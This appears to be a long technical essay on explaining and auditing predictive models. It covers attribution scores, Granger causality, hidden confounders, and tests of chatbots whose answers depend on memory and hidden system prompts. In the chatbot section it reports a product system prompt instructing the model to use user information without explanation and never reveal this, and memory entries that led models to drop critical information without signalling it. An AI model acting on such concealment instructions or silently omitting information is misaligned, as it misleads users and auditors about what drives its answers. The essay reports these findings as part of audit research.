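The gap grows with the number of copies. If k copies share the weight equally, each gets a score of 0.5/k². Ten copies would get 0.005 each and 0.05 in total, a tenth of what they contribute together. In practice, neighbouring pixels are often near-duplicates. Schwab and Karlen note that removing one pixel from a large image is unlikely to change the output much, so they mask blocks of pixels instead.

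Retraining instead gives each copy a score of zero, because a new model trained without one of them is just as accurate, as with the two offices that publish the same series. The mixture of experts trains a separate auxiliary predictor with each expert left out, so both copies would also score zero if those predictors were ideal. If W is the only source of information, all the differences are then zero and the shares are undefined.

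Schwab and colleagues write that their definition naturally handles features that are useful only in combination, because it gives each of them equal credit. It does so for Chamberlain's two coin tosses, whose product is the target. Removing either coin makes the best forecast 0 and raises the error from 0 to 1, so each coin gets a score of 1. But the scores add up to 2, twice the gain from having both coins. Removing one input at a time gives too much credit to inputs that are useful only together, and too little to inputs that can replace each other.

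Shapley values of the error solve this problem because they add up to the total reduction in error. With the duplicate fields, adding the first copy reduces the error by 0.375 and adding the second reduces it by another 0.125. Averaged over the two orders, each copy gets 0.25, which adds up to the full 0.5. Covert and colleagues list two methods of this kind, LossSHAP for single predictions and SAGE for whole datasets. However, both still measure how much an input helps predict the true target.

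### Measuring the change in output

To find out what the model depends on, an auditor can ignore the target and compare the model's outputs with and without an input. Covert and colleagues classify occlusion as a method of this kind. Like CXPlain, occlusion replaces one input at a time with zero, but it records the change in the prediction instead of the change in the error. For the model with output W, a patient with four extra tests gets a score of 4, so the model no longer appears independent of W.

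Another option is to keep the error formula but treat the model's original output as the truth. Under squared error, an input's score is then (f − g)², and the last column of the hospital table shows its average. The scores cannot be negative, so they can be turned into shares unless they are all zero. The calculation takes the same N(p + 1) runs as CXPlain but does not need the true values of the target. An explainer could learn these scores just as well.

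This remedy does not help with every kind of redundancy. Suppose a model outputs 1, raising an alarm, if either of two blood tests is positive, and both are positive for some patient. Changing either result alone to negative leaves the output at 1, so both inputs score zero, although changing both would cancel the alarm. The auditor needs to change the inputs together, or use Shapley values, which give each test a score of 0.5.

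The error score still suits some purposes. A hospital deciding whether to keep paying for a measurement wants to know how much worse its forecasts would be without it. The Austrian customer who was refused a phone contract would instead need to know the change in the model's output.

### The masking tests

To test whether CXPlain finds the right inputs, Schwab and Karlen trained one model to tell handwritten 8s from 3s and another to tell gorillas from zebras in photographs. They divided each image into 196 blocks, so scoring one training image took 197 runs of the model. LIME and SHAP used 10,000 altered versions of each image they explained.

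In each test, they took 100 new images and masked the pixels that each method ranked highest, the top 10% for digits and the top 30% for photographs. They then measured how far the log odds of the model's answer fell. The log odds of a probability p are log(p/(1 − p)), so a drop in probability from 99% to 50% lowers the log odds by 4.6. A larger fall meant that the method had done better at finding the pixels that mattered.

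On the digits, the best version of CXPlain did about as well as DeepSHAP, a fast version of SHAP for neural networks. On the photographs, it did significantly better than LIME, the next best method. The earlier mixture of experts had done about as well as SHAP on a similar digit test.

These results show that the explainer's rankings reflect something real about the model, but they can't separate an input's usefulness for getting the right answer from the model's dependence on it. The loss for such classifiers is usually −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the true answer. The loss and the log odds both depend only on p, so the block whose removal raises the loss most also lowers the log odds of the true answer most. The two models were right on 99.85% and 96.73% of test images, so the true answer was nearly always the model's answer. A fairer test of the error score would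 include a model that is often wrong.

The comparison may also have disadvantaged LIME and SHAP. They can give negative scores to pixels that count against the model's answer, but Schwab and Karlen took the absolute value of all scores to put them on the same scale. A pixel that counts strongly against "gorilla" would then rank as important, and masking it would make the model more confident in "gorilla", which would lower the method's result.

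*Back to the Baseline* (2025) examines tests that delete or insert pixels in order of importance, and argues that the ranking of attribution methods depends heavily on what replaces the missing pixels. A method that ranks first when the test covers regions with black squares may rank lower when the test blurs them instead.

In *FastSHAP*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) tried to avoid unrealistic masked images by training a separate model to imitate the original model's output when parts of the image are missing. They removed regions from 1,000 images in order of importance and recorded how often the separate model still agreed with the original answer. In the table below, exclusion is the average agreement as the most important regions are removed, so lower is better. Inclusion is the average agreement as those regions are added to an empty image, so higher is better. CIFAR-10 is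 a collection of small photographs, Imagenette is a collection of larger ones, and KernelSHAP is the version of SHAP that works for any model.

| Method | CIFAR-10 exclusion | CIFAR-10 inclusion | Imagenette exclusion | Imagenette inclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
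| CXPlain | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

CXPlain ranked in the middle on exclusion but had the lowest inclusion score of all eight methods on both collections, by a narrow margin. This is a worse result than in the original paper. One possible reason is that CXPlain scores one region at a time, which underrates regions that can replace each other. The test also somewhat favours FastSHAP, because FastSHAP learned from a model trained in nearly the same way as the evaluation model.

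### Speed and successors

Speed is the main argument for trained explainers. In the digit test, the mixture of experts needed 3 seconds of processor time for 100 images, compared with 982 for SHAP and 2,063 for LIME. On 17,316 of the prescription series, it needed 2 seconds, while LIME took almost three hours and SHAP more than eight days, even with only five altered versions of each case.

An explainer for an existing model also has to be trained. In Jethani and colleagues' tests on Imagenette, CXPlain took 93 minutes to train and then 0.04 minutes to explain 1,000 images. KernelSHAP took 1,089.5 minutes to explain the same images, so CXPlain would save time after about 85 images. On CIFAR-10, where training took 538 minutes, CXPlain would save time after about 1,200 images.

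FastSHAP also trains an explainer, but replaces the error score with Shapley values of the output. It never computes exact Shapley values, because doing so for thousands of training images would be far too slow. During training, it repeatedly picks an image and a random set of regions, then adjusts the explainer so that the sum of those regions' scores is closer to the change in output they produce together.

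The hospital model with fever and tests shows why this works. Its output is 0 with neither input, 2 with fever alone, 1 with tests alone and 6 with both. The two scores must add up to 6 and should be as close as possible to 2 and 1. Scores of 3.5 and 2.5 give the smallest squared error, and these are the Shapley values. With more inputs, the procedure also needs the right weights for sets of different sizes.

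By default, FastSHAP estimates the output conditional on the visible regions, so its scores, like other conditional scores, can be nonzero for an input that the model doesn't use. Users can choose interventional removal or a fixed baseline instead. *FW-Shapley* (2025) extended trained explainers to weighted Shapley values and also used them to score training examples in order to find mislabeled ones.

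### How certain are the scores?

An explainer can be wrong about a new case, so Schwab and Karlen added a measure of uncertainty based on the bootstrap. They draw N cases at random from the N training cases, allowing repeats, and train an explainer on them. They repeat this M times to get M explainers, each trained on slightly different data. The score is the median of the explainers' estimates, and its confidence interval is the range covering the middle 90% of them.

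They checked whether wide intervals signal mistakes by comparing each pixel block's rank according to the explainer with its true rank, found by masking the block and measuring the change in log odds. On 100 new digit images, the width of intervals from as few as five explainers correlated significantly with the size of the ranking errors, and the correlation was stronger with 100 explainers. The check covered only the 2.5% of pixels with the largest true effects.

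*Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers* (2022) tested these intervals in another way. It assumes that an explanation is less reliable where the decision boundary, the line between cases that the model classifies differently, is complicated. In one test, the boundary wiggled rapidly in the middle of the data and was smooth elsewhere, but CXPlain's uncertainty was about the same everywhere. In another, simplifying a model of census data should have reduced the uncertainty, but CXPlain's average rose from 0.064 to 0.069, while the average for the paper's own method fell from 1.573 to 1.158.

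This result does not contradict the earlier one, because the two methods define uncertainty differently. Bootstrap intervals show how much the scores would change if the explainer had learned from different cases. If every explainer smooths over the same complicated boundary, they will all agree and the interval will be narrow. A flaw in the score itself would not widen the interval either. A hundred explainers trained on error differences could agree closely on an input's share, but that share would still measure the input's contribution to the model's accuracy.

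## Does the hidden-confounder problem disappear when the system under test is a model?

Schwab and Karlen call their score causal because a model seems to meet two conditions that Granger assumed but nobody can verify for an economy: the cause comes before the effect, and the data include every relevant variable. A program always receives its inputs before it computes its output. Deterministic hardware and software return the same output for the same inputs, so nothing outside the inputs affects the output. If this is right, no hidden confounder can create a false link between an input and the output.

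The argument is about the model's output, but their score measures errors in predicting the target, so hidden confounders in the world still affect the score. For the argument to apply, a tester has to measure whether an input helps to predict the model's own output.

### When the tester controls every input

The risk model from earlier computes f = 2x₁ + x₂ + 3x₁x₂, where x₁ is fever and x₂ is the number of extra tests. Suppose that severity, which nobody records, raises both. Severity can affect the output only by changing fever or tests, because the program has no other inputs. For a patient with one degree of fever and one extra test, the output is 6. If the tester sets the number of extra tests to zero and runs the model again, the output falls to 2. Fever was the same in both runs, so the tests account for the whole difference of 4, however closely fever and tests are related among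 real patients.

In *Model Explanations via the Axiomatic Causal Lens*, Biradar, Viswanathan and Zick (2021) assume that a model's output depends only on its inputs, though unknown outside factors determine those inputs and can make them correlated. They define a set of inputs as a cause of a decision if changing them could reverse the decision but changing only some of them could not. In their example, a lender approves applicants who have a credit score over 700 and a bank balance over $3,000. For someone with a score of 750 and a balance of $2,500, the balance is the only cause of the rejection. If the score were 650, the cause would be the score and the balance together, even if losing a job had lowered both.

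A tester who can't run the model but has a complete log of its inputs and outputs can avoid hidden confounders too. If the best possible prediction of the output gets worse when the number of tests is left out, some patients must match on every other input but receive different outputs. In a deterministic program, only the number of tests can explain that difference, so the predictive gain proves that the model depends on it. The proof requires the best possible prediction, because linear Granger tests can give false positives.

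The lack of a gain in prediction proves much less. In the earlier example of two identical fields, each with a weight of 0.25, either field alone predicts the output perfectly, so adding the other gives no gain. Yet raising one field by 4 raises the output by 1. A tester who can change the inputs directly doesn't need Granger's kind of inference, because two runs, one before the change and one after, are enough to find this dependence without statistics or assumptions about how the inputs are related.

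Direct tests are limited too, because an input may affect the output only for some values of the other inputs. A single changed output proves that the model depends on the input, but if the output stays the same, the input may still matter in cases the tester has not tried. Ruling out dependence on one input by trial alone could take about a million runs for a model with 20 yes-or-no inputs.

### When the log leaves out an input

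Suppose the hypothetical hospital starts measuring severity, S, and buys a model that uses it to forecast length of stay. The best forecast is S, so the model outputs S. An outside auditor receives a log that includes the model's outputs and the number of tests, W, but not severity.

S and e₁ each have variance 1, and W = S + e₁. Without W, the auditor's best prediction of the output is always 0, and its average squared error is 1. With W, the best prediction is 0.5W and the error falls to 0.5. With 100 patients in the log, F would be about 98, above the threshold of 3.9.

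But W is not an input to this model. In Pearl's notation, E[output | W = 4] = 2 but E[output | do(W = 4)] = 0. Severity, which is hidden, now confounds the number of tests and the model's output, just as it confounded the number of tests and the length of stay. Schwab and Karlen's argument does not apply because the auditor's data don't include the variable that determines the output.

An incomplete log can also hide a real dependence. If the model's output were W − 2S, each extra test would raise it by 1. But patients with more tests are also sicker on average, which would lower the output by the same amount, so in a log without S, the output and W would be independent.

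The auditor can sometimes notice that an input is missing from the log. If a deterministic model gave different outputs to two patients with identical records, the records must omit something it uses. This check works in the first example, where patients with the same number of tests have different severities. It would fail if doctors ordered tests strictly according to severity, because W would equal S and predict the output perfectly. The auditor could not tell from the log whether the model used W or S.

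### Finding direct causes in a complete log

Even with a complete log, the auditor has to work out which of perhaps a hundred inputs the model uses. Chen and Bhatia (2025) offer a framework for this in *Modeling and Discovering Direct Causes for Predictive Models*. They consider a model that predicts a patient's symptom from age, disease and prescription. Changing the prescription can change the model's prediction, because the prescription is one of its inputs. A causal graph of the world might not show this. Doctors prescribe drugs because of symptoms, so the graph might have an arrow from symptom to prescription, which would imply that changing the prescription does not affect the symptom.

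They therefore draw a different kind of graph for the model, called a predictive graph. The features may affect one another and may share hidden causes, but the only possible link between a feature and the output is an arrow from the feature to the output. This builds in Schwab and Karlen's two conditions. A feature is a direct cause of the output if changing it, with all the others held at some fixed values, changes the probability of some output. The definition allows random outputs, as long as the randomness has no cause in common with the features.

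Chen and Bhatia prove that if every combination of input values has a positive probability, input Xᵢ is a direct cause of the output Ŷ exactly when

P(Ŷ | all inputs) ≠ P(Ŷ | all inputs except Xᵢ).

This is Chamberlain's version of Granger causality applied to a model. Here, an input improves the prediction if and only if the model depends on it. The duplicate fields don't meet the condition on combinations, because no patient has 3 tests in one field and 5 in the other.

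The difficulty is the amount of data. To hold 100 yes-or-no inputs fixed, the auditor would need at least one case for each of their 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. Chen and Bhatia therefore look for the smallest set of inputs that makes all the others useless for predicting the output. They prove that this set consists of exactly the direct causes under either of two further assumptions:

- *Canonicity*: the independences in the data are exactly those that some causal graph implies.
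- *Weak faithfulness*: the output remains statistically dependent on each direct cause, whichever other inputs the auditor holds fixed.

Search algorithms can find this set by discarding an input as soon as they find that it is independent of the output given some group of the other inputs. They try small groups first. Chen and Bhatia skip some of these tests by using the rule that if an input is informative about the output given some group, it remains informative after the group is expanded with inputs unrelated to both that input and the original group.

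A model that receives Chamberlain's two coin tosses and returns their product violates both of the further assumptions. Every combination of tosses occurs, so the full test correctly identifies both tosses as direct causes of the output. But each toss on its own is independent of the output, so a fast search would discard both at its first step.

Chen and Bhatia tested the algorithms on simulated systems of 100 variables with 100,000 cases each. When both assumptions held and the output had 7 to 10 direct causes, average accuracy was between 85% and 97%. In a second set of simulations, which guaranteed only canonicity, it was between 71% and 87%. In one comparison with 10 direct causes, the new rule cut the number of tests from 4,477 to 1,931 with no loss of accuracy. These figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because when an algorithm returned too many causes, they kept only the most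 significant ones, up to the true number, which an auditor would not know.

None of this helps if the log omits an input. If the log contains only W and the output, the test would identify W as a direct cause.

### When the explanation uses human terms

Even an auditor with full access may want an explanation in terms other than the model's inputs. An image classifier receives pixels, but a user would rather know whether it responds to the shape of a bird's wing. Changing a single background pixel has almost no effect, but replacing the whole background could change the answer.

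Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, point out that hidden confounders return when the inputs are described as human-level features. The pixels are a complete list of inputs, but nobody can be sure that a list of human-level features is complete. Suppose seabirds mostly appear against water and the network responds to the water. Webbed feet will then predict its output even if it ignores feet, and the reason will be missing from any feature list that omits the background. Interventional Shapley values can also fail when a feature is missing. Sani and colleagues give an example in which omitting one feature changes another's score from nonzero to zero.

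Their method needs only a set of cases with the named features and the model's output for each. They apply FCI, a search algorithm that allows for hidden variables, as the time-series algorithms described earlier do. They add the background knowledge that the output does not cause anything in the image. FCI can then classify a feature linked to the output as a cause, as a non-cause that shares a hidden cause with the output, or as a possible cause for which confounding can't be ruled out.

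To test the method, Sani and colleagues generated images containing horizontal bars, vertical bars, circles and triangles, and built a classifier whose output depended only on the two kinds of bar. Circles and horizontal bars both made triangles more likely. With their settings, a triangle appears in about 62% of images with a horizontal bar and 17% of those without, so triangles predict the output although the classifier ignores them. They then omitted horizontal bars from the list of features, which made them a hidden confounder. FCI correctly classified vertical bars as a possible cause, and triangles as sharing a hidden cause with the output.

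The circles make this possible, much as the dam's random releases did for the two streams. Circles make triangles more likely, so if triangles affected the output, circles would help to predict it. Circles don't help on their own, but they become useful once the auditor knows whether the image contains a triangle, because a triangle without a circle probably came with a horizontal bar.

Sani and colleagues also applied the method to two real tasks. In the first, a network sorted 3,538 photographs of birds into nine groups, with 86.57% accuracy on test images. They described each bird by 26 attributes and ran FCI on 50 resampled versions of the data. FCI most consistently identified wing shape, wing pattern and tail shape as causes or possible causes. LIME and SHAP highlighted parts of the bird's body but could not distinguish wing shape from wing pattern, which occupy the same pixels.

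The second network detected pneumonia in chest X-rays with 74.55% accuracy. Of seven findings taken from radiologists' reports, the most consistent causes or possible causes of the network's predictions were infiltration (a hazy area in the lung), atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung) and effusion (fluid around it). Sani and colleagues call this reassuring because these findings are clinically relevant to pneumonia.

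The results on real images are much weaker evidence than the simulation. Nobody altered the wings or lungs in the images to check the answers, and a finding's clinical relevance does not show that the network uses it. In the X-ray data, the 120 healthy images were those whose reports listed no findings, so any image with one of the seven findings was a pneumonia image. Anything else the network used to recognise pneumonia images would therefore be associated with the findings too. FCI is designed to distinguish such associations from causes, but the consistency figures count possible causes together with definite ones, so a finding could rank highly only because the data did not rule out confounding.

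FCI also assumes faithfulness, and it works poorly when some features determine others exactly. But it requires only the model's predictions, so an auditor can use it even if the owner will not let outsiders run the model.

An auditor who can run the model may be able to edit the image instead. Sani and colleagues describe a 2020 case in which Google's image-labelling service labelled a dark-skinned hand holding a thermometer "gun" and a light-skinned hand holding one "electronic device". When someone crudely recoloured the dark skin light beige, the label became "monocular". This shows that the label depended on something the edit changed, most likely the skin colour, though a crude edit may also have changed edges or texture. Google apologised and revised the system, but said there was no evidence of systemic bias related to skin tone. The dermatologists who drew on real skin had a cleaner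 test, because they added only ink.

### When the output depends on chance or hidden state

Chatbots and similar products are a harder case because their makers rarely let a tester see or set everything that affects an answer. The language model inside such a product writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually uses those probabilities to pick one at random. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, explain that the output is still fully determined by the combination of the full text the model receives, the state of the random-number generator and the details of the computation. Schwab and Karlen's argument would hold if all of these counted as inputs, but users normally control only a small part of them.

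Random choice alone does not create false links, because it is unrelated to the inputs, but it means that a tester learns little from a single comparison. In one of Hydari and Iqbal's examples, a customer-service system looks up the order with probability 0.64, escalates the case with probability 0.20, asks for clarification with probability 0.14 and refuses with probability 0.02. Two runs of the identical request would lead to different actions 53% of the time. To find out whether changing one word has an effect, a tester therefore has to compare how often each action occurs over many runs. An 80% chance of detecting a rise in escalations from 20% to 30% requires about 300 runs of each version.

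Turning off random sampling is not enough to make such a system deterministic. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025) reports that 1,000 runs of the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" produced 80 different answers, on a large open model that always chose the most probable token. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". A server processes many users' requests together, and the number of requests affects the order in which it adds numbers, which changes how it rounds them. With software that kept the order fixed, all 1,000 answers were identical, though in a separate speed test that software took 42 seconds instead of 26. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that such computational differences matter most for tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and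 0.8, and hardly at all for those near 0 or 1.

Other people's requests are a hidden cause of a user's answer. They confound the test only if they are also related to the user's input, for example if a tester sends all the original prompts at night and all the altered ones at noon. Sending the two versions in random order solves this.

Memory is a more serious problem, because what a product has stored about a user is likely to be related to what that user types. People who like short answers may also ask short questions. If the product has stored that preference and leaves out warnings to keep its answers short, an auditor who has only the questions and answers will find that short questions get fewer warnings, and may wrongly conclude that the model responds to the length of the question.

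*Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) showed that memory can have this kind of effect by changing only the memory. The experiment used 100 everyday decisions about matters such as health, money and safety. In one comparison, the question and saved facts stayed the same, but one version of the memory also contained the line "Prefers short, simple answers". With that line, the share of answers missing a critical piece of information rose from 16% to 64% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and from 4–9% to 12–27% for the other four models. Most of the incomplete answers gave no sign that anything was missing. Users may not know that such a line exists, because the system mostly selects what goes into ChatGPT's memory, according to *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026).

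Products also add hidden instructions, called system prompts, to what the user types. *AISPA* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined the system prompts of 88 commercial products and notes that companies rarely disclose them. One prompt included instructions to work the user's information into answers without explanation and never to reveal this. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) points out that several companies may each add instructions without seeing the others'. The study tested six commercial models with descriptions of 50 demographic groups and found that moving information from the user's message to the system prompt changed the output. A log that records the information but not where it appeared would therefore be incomplete.

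Together, these factors can have a large effect. In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) had 800 users of ChatGPT and Gemini paste identical prompts into their own accounts, then compared the answers with those from the same models accessed directly, without user history. When asked to recommend companies, the models named Tesla 93% of the time when accessed directly but 35% in users' accounts. Personal history probably explains much of this difference, but the experiment doesn't isolate its effect, since the chat products may also have had different hidden instructions.

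A tester who cannot see the hidden state can still find out whether a change to the prompt affects the answers. If she chooses at random which version to send, the version cannot be related to memory, instructions or server load, except by chance, so a consistent difference in the answers must come from the change. Each trial needs a fresh session with memory switched off or reset, since otherwise the product could store something from one trial and use it in the next. The result applies only to the hidden state during the test. A change of wording that has no effect in an empty account might affect the answers for a user with stored preferences.

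The hidden instructions may change during an experiment. *Don't Change My View* (2025) builds on a statistical test that judges whether two sets of answers came from the same prompt, using only the answers. A tester could send the same questions before and after the experiment and apply such a test. A positive result would show that something had changed, but not what. To attribute a difference to memory or retrieved text, someone with access to the system has to save the full text that reached the model and replay it with one part altered.

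### What each kind of access permits

The table assumes that the tester wants to know what the model's output depends on.

| Access | Conclusion it permits |
|---|---|
| Can set every input and fix the randomness and stored state | One changed output proves dependence on the altered input. Unchanged outputs rule it out only for the cases tried. |
| Can set some inputs, while others stay hidden | With random assignment and repeated runs, a difference shows dependence on the altered input under the current hidden state. |
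| Can edit a human-level feature, such as skin colour in a photograph | A changed output shows dependence on something the edit changed. |
| Complete log of inputs and outputs, but no way to run the model | An input that improves the best possible prediction of the output, given all the others, is one the model depends on. The lack of a gain shows independence only if every combination of inputs can occur. |
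| Human-level features and outputs for many cases | If faithfulness holds, a search such as FCI can identify some causes and some confounded features, but may leave others undecided. |
| Log that omits some inputs | A predictive gain shows only an association. The model may ignore the recorded feature, or depend on one that shows no gain. |

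## Does a model's need for a feature show that the feature causes the outcome?

A spurious feature can improve a forecast just as much as a cause can. Even so, when a network forecasts a target less accurately without some feature, some researchers take this as evidence that the feature affects the target in the real world.

### Equal gains

In the invented hospital, severity raises both the number of tests, W, and the length of stay, R, while extra tests have no effect on anyone's stay. The best forecast is 0.5W, with an error of 1.5, compared with 2 without W. Imagine another hospital where tests really do lengthen stays, because patients wait for the results:

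R = 0.5W + e

If W again has variance 2 and e is independent noise with variance 1.5, the two hospitals' records have the same distribution, just as the two streams' records do with or without a channel. Training on either hospital's records produces the same model, with the same predictive gain of 0.5, and any attribution method gives the same scores. But ordering two fewer tests per patient would shorten the average stay by a day in one hospital and not at all in the other.

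Now suppose both hospitals start ordering tests by a fixed routine, such as by the day of the week a patient arrives. W keeps its variance of 2 but is no longer related to severity. At the hospital where tests have no effect, the old model's error becomes 2 + 0.5² × 2 = 2.5, while masking W with its average gives an error of 2. The score based on the difference in error therefore falls from 0.5 to −0.5.

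| | Tests have no effect | Tests lengthen stays |
|---|---|---|
| Score of W before the routine | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Error with W under the routine | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Score of W under the routine | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Squared change in output when W is masked, before and after | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The last row measures model dependence, which stays the same because nobody has changed the model. The hospitals' results differ only under the new way of ordering tests. But a negative score would not prove that tests have no effect. If each test lengthened the stay by 0.1 days, the score under the routine would still be −0.3, because the model would overstate the effect fivefold.

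### Walking alone

A more limited inference may be justified when researchers already know something about the system. In *You Mostly Walk Alone*, Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) studied networks that forecast the path of a pedestrian, vehicle or athlete from its own past movements and those of its neighbours. Developers had attributed these networks' accuracy partly to how they handled interactions, such as two people steering around each other.

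Makansi and colleagues calculated Shapley values of the forecasting error. They removed a neighbour by cutting its link to the target person inside the network, and removed the target person's own past by replacing it with that of someone standing still. For each forecast they took the Shapley value of the most helpful neighbour, then averaged these values over the dataset. Picking the most helpful neighbour tends to inflate the result, because one of them will often seem useful by chance.

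Even so, the neighbours' average contribution was close to zero on three standard benchmarks: one of pedestrians, one of people and vehicles on the Stanford campus, and one of city traffic. A random person or vehicle added to the scene contributed about as much as the real neighbours. The networks forecast almost entirely from the target's own past.

The researchers then trained the networks on basketball games, where they expected interactions to matter more. The table shows errors with all neighbours present and with all of them removed. Each network predicts several paths, and the error is the average distance between the true path and the closest predicted path. Trajectron++ is an existing network, and Trajectron++Edge is the researchers' variant, which has a separate link for each neighbour and processes past movements with a deeper network.

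| Network | Pedestrians | City traffic | Basketball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | 0.30 → 0.31 | 0.49 → 0.49 | 4.86 → 6.62 |
| Trajectron++Edge | 0.30 → 0.30 | 0.26 → 0.26 | 4.78 → 7.49 |

In city traffic, the variant almost halved the error without relying on neighbours. An accurate forecast is therefore poor evidence that a network has learned about interactions, even if its design allows for them.

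Makansi and colleagues set three conditions for interpreting such scores causally: every influence must take some time, no hidden variable may affect several of the measured ones, and the forecast must use all the relevant past information. The first two are also conditions of the theorem that links Granger causality to intervention.

A trained network may well fail the last condition, so a low score does not rule out influence. Pedestrians avoid one another, so the near-zero scores mean either that the networks had not learned this or that avoidance was too rare in the benchmarks to affect the average. A high score is more informative, because a network can't gain accuracy from neighbours whose movements contain no useful information. If the other two conditions hold, a high score suggests a real influence.

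It is doubtful that basketball meets the condition about hidden variables. A team may be running a rehearsed play, which the network does not receive as an input. Two teammates would then move together even if neither was reacting to the other. It is still reasonable to conclude that players influence one another, but partly because we already know from watching games that defenders follow attackers.

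The rise in error from 4.86 to 6.62 also differs from the gain in Granger's test, which would compare the network with a second network trained without neighbours. The second network might have had an error below 6.62, since it would have learned to predict without them.

### Networks trained to find causes

Other researchers train forecasting networks specifically to find Granger-causal links. *CAUSE* (Zhang, Panum and colleagues, 2020) does this for sequences of events, such as the television programmes a person watches. Earlier methods mostly used Hawkes processes, in which each past event independently raises the chance of later ones. These processes cannot represent, for example, maintenance that makes breakdowns less likely, or two drugs that are harmful only in combination.

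CAUSE trains a recurrent network to forecast how many events of each type will occur before the next recorded event. It then uses integrated gradients to divide each forecast among the past events, with a baseline in which those events keep their times but lose their types. To score the link from military programmes to news, for example, CAUSE adds up the credit that military programmes receive in all forecasts of news and divides the total by the number of military programmes. The score is negative if military programmes make news less likely.

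The baseline never occurs in real data, so the network's output for it could be meaningless. The researchers therefore added a penalty during training that pushes this output towards zero.

They compared CAUSE with four other methods on data with known or approximately known links. Each score below is again the probability that a method ranks a true link above an absent one.

| Data | CAUSE | Best other method |
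|---|---|---|
| Simulation: events encourage others | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Simulation: events discourage others | 0.92 | 0.55 |
| Simulation: pairs of events have a joint effect | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Quotations spreading among 100 websites | 0.62 | 0.54 |

CAUSE did worse than its competitors only on data from a Hawkes process, which suited them. But the simulations recorded every event type, so they did not test CAUSE against hidden confounders. The website data probably contain some. A speech may lead many sites to print the same quotation, some faster than others. The fast sites will then help to forecast the slow ones without influencing them. The "true" links between sites are also only approximate, since they are based on whether one site has web links to another.

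*GCAD* (2025), a method for detecting anomalies, measures Granger causality more directly from a trained forecaster. It scores the link from one series to another by summing the absolute gradients of the forecast with respect to the first series' recent values. Both methods measure what the forecast depends on, so they will report a spurious feature if the network has learned to use it.

In *On the ability of Deep Neural Networks to Learn Granger Causality*, Sultan and Ombao (2025) measure forecast errors instead. Many earlier methods train a separate network for each series, with a penalty that removes unneeded inputs. Sultan and Ombao argue that this is unnecessary because a single network that forecasts all the series together will learn the Granger-causal links if it has enough data and does not overfit.

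To test whether series A Granger-causes series B, they mask A's past and check whether the forecast of B gets worse on new data. They repeat this many times, each time switching off a different random selection of the network's internal units. The same units are off in the masked and unmasked runs, so that only the masking differs. The score is the share of repetitions in which masking A raised the error. It measures how consistent the effect is rather than how large, so a series gets the highest possible score if masking it raises the error by even a tiny amount every time.

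In simulations with three series and 1,000 time steps, the method ranked the links perfectly when one series drove the other two and when two drove the third. It scored 0.88 on a chain in which A drives B, which drives C. The researchers also report that the network learned the links in larger simulations, including a nonlinear one with 20 variables.

In the test with a common driver, the network received the driver as an input, so the perfect result doesn't show that the method can handle hidden confounders. Without that input, the driver's two effects could have helped to forecast each other, as in Shojaie and Fox's simulation.

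Sultan and Ombao also applied the method to 20-second recordings of brain activity from ten people with Alzheimer's disease and ten healthy people. The healthy group showed links, absent in the Alzheimer's group, from the front of the brain to the central and temporal regions. This difference may help tell the groups apart, but nobody knows the true links, and several electrodes can pick up activity from the same source.

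### Leaving a feature out or randomising it

Even when a feature is a cause, the drop in accuracy without it can be a bad measure of how strong its effect is. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying causal influences*, give the example of a vaccine that works less well in old people, who also request it more often. In an extreme version, almost all old people and almost no young people are vaccinated. Vaccination can then be predicted from age, so leaving it out of a forecast of infections would hardly reduce accuracy, even if the vaccine were very effective.

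They propose randomising the feature instead. In the vaccine example, this means giving the same number of doses to randomly chosen people. They define causal strength as the difference between the probability distributions before and after randomising. They prove that it equals the information the feature adds once the other causes are known, plus a correction that is never negative and is zero if the feature is independent of the other causes. Leaving a feature out can therefore understate its strength but not overstate it, provided there are no hidden confounders.

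The understatement can be extreme when two series copy each other. In one of their examples, both series have variance 1, and

Xₜ = aYₜ₋₁ + noise

Yₜ = aXₜ₋₁ + noise,

where a² = 0.99 and the noise has variance 0.01. Almost all the variation in Y comes from X. But Y's own value from two steps earlier is nearly as informative, so leaving X out raises the forecasting error only from 0.01 to 0.0199. Replacing X with random draws from its overall distribution, while keeping the same forecasting equation, would raise the error to 1.99. As the noise shrinks towards zero, leaving X out never does more than double the error, but the causal strength grows without limit.

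Makansi and colleagues checked whether this mattered for basketball by replacing neighbours with random players from other games instead of removing them. The Shapley values changed only slightly.

Randomising a model's recorded input does not solve confounding, however. Shuffling the recorded numbers of tests among patients and rerunning the model 0.5W would raise its error from 1.5 to 2.5 in both invented hospitals, including the one where tests have no effect. The fixed routine shuffles the tests themselves, which gives an error of 2.5 in the hospital where tests have no effect and 1.5 in the other.

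### Looking for stable relations

Researchers can rarely shuffle the tests themselves, but they may have records from hospitals that order tests in different ways. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, developed a method for such data called invariant causal prediction. It relies on the idea that if you know all the direct causes of a target, the relation between them and the target stays the same when other parts of the system change. The method works as follows:

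1. Divide the records into environments, such as hospitals or periods. The division must not depend on the target or on anything the target affects.
2. For every possible set of features, including the empty set, fit a forecast of the target.
3. Test whether the coefficients and the distribution of the errors are the same in every environment, and reject the set if they are not.
4. Report only the features that belong to every set that passed.

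Suppose hospital A, the invented hospital where tests have no effect, starts recording severity, S. Hospital B orders tests by the fixed routine, and S has variance 2 among its patients, compared with 1 at hospital A.

| Features in the forecast | Hospital A | Hospital B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | error 2 | error 3 | rejected |
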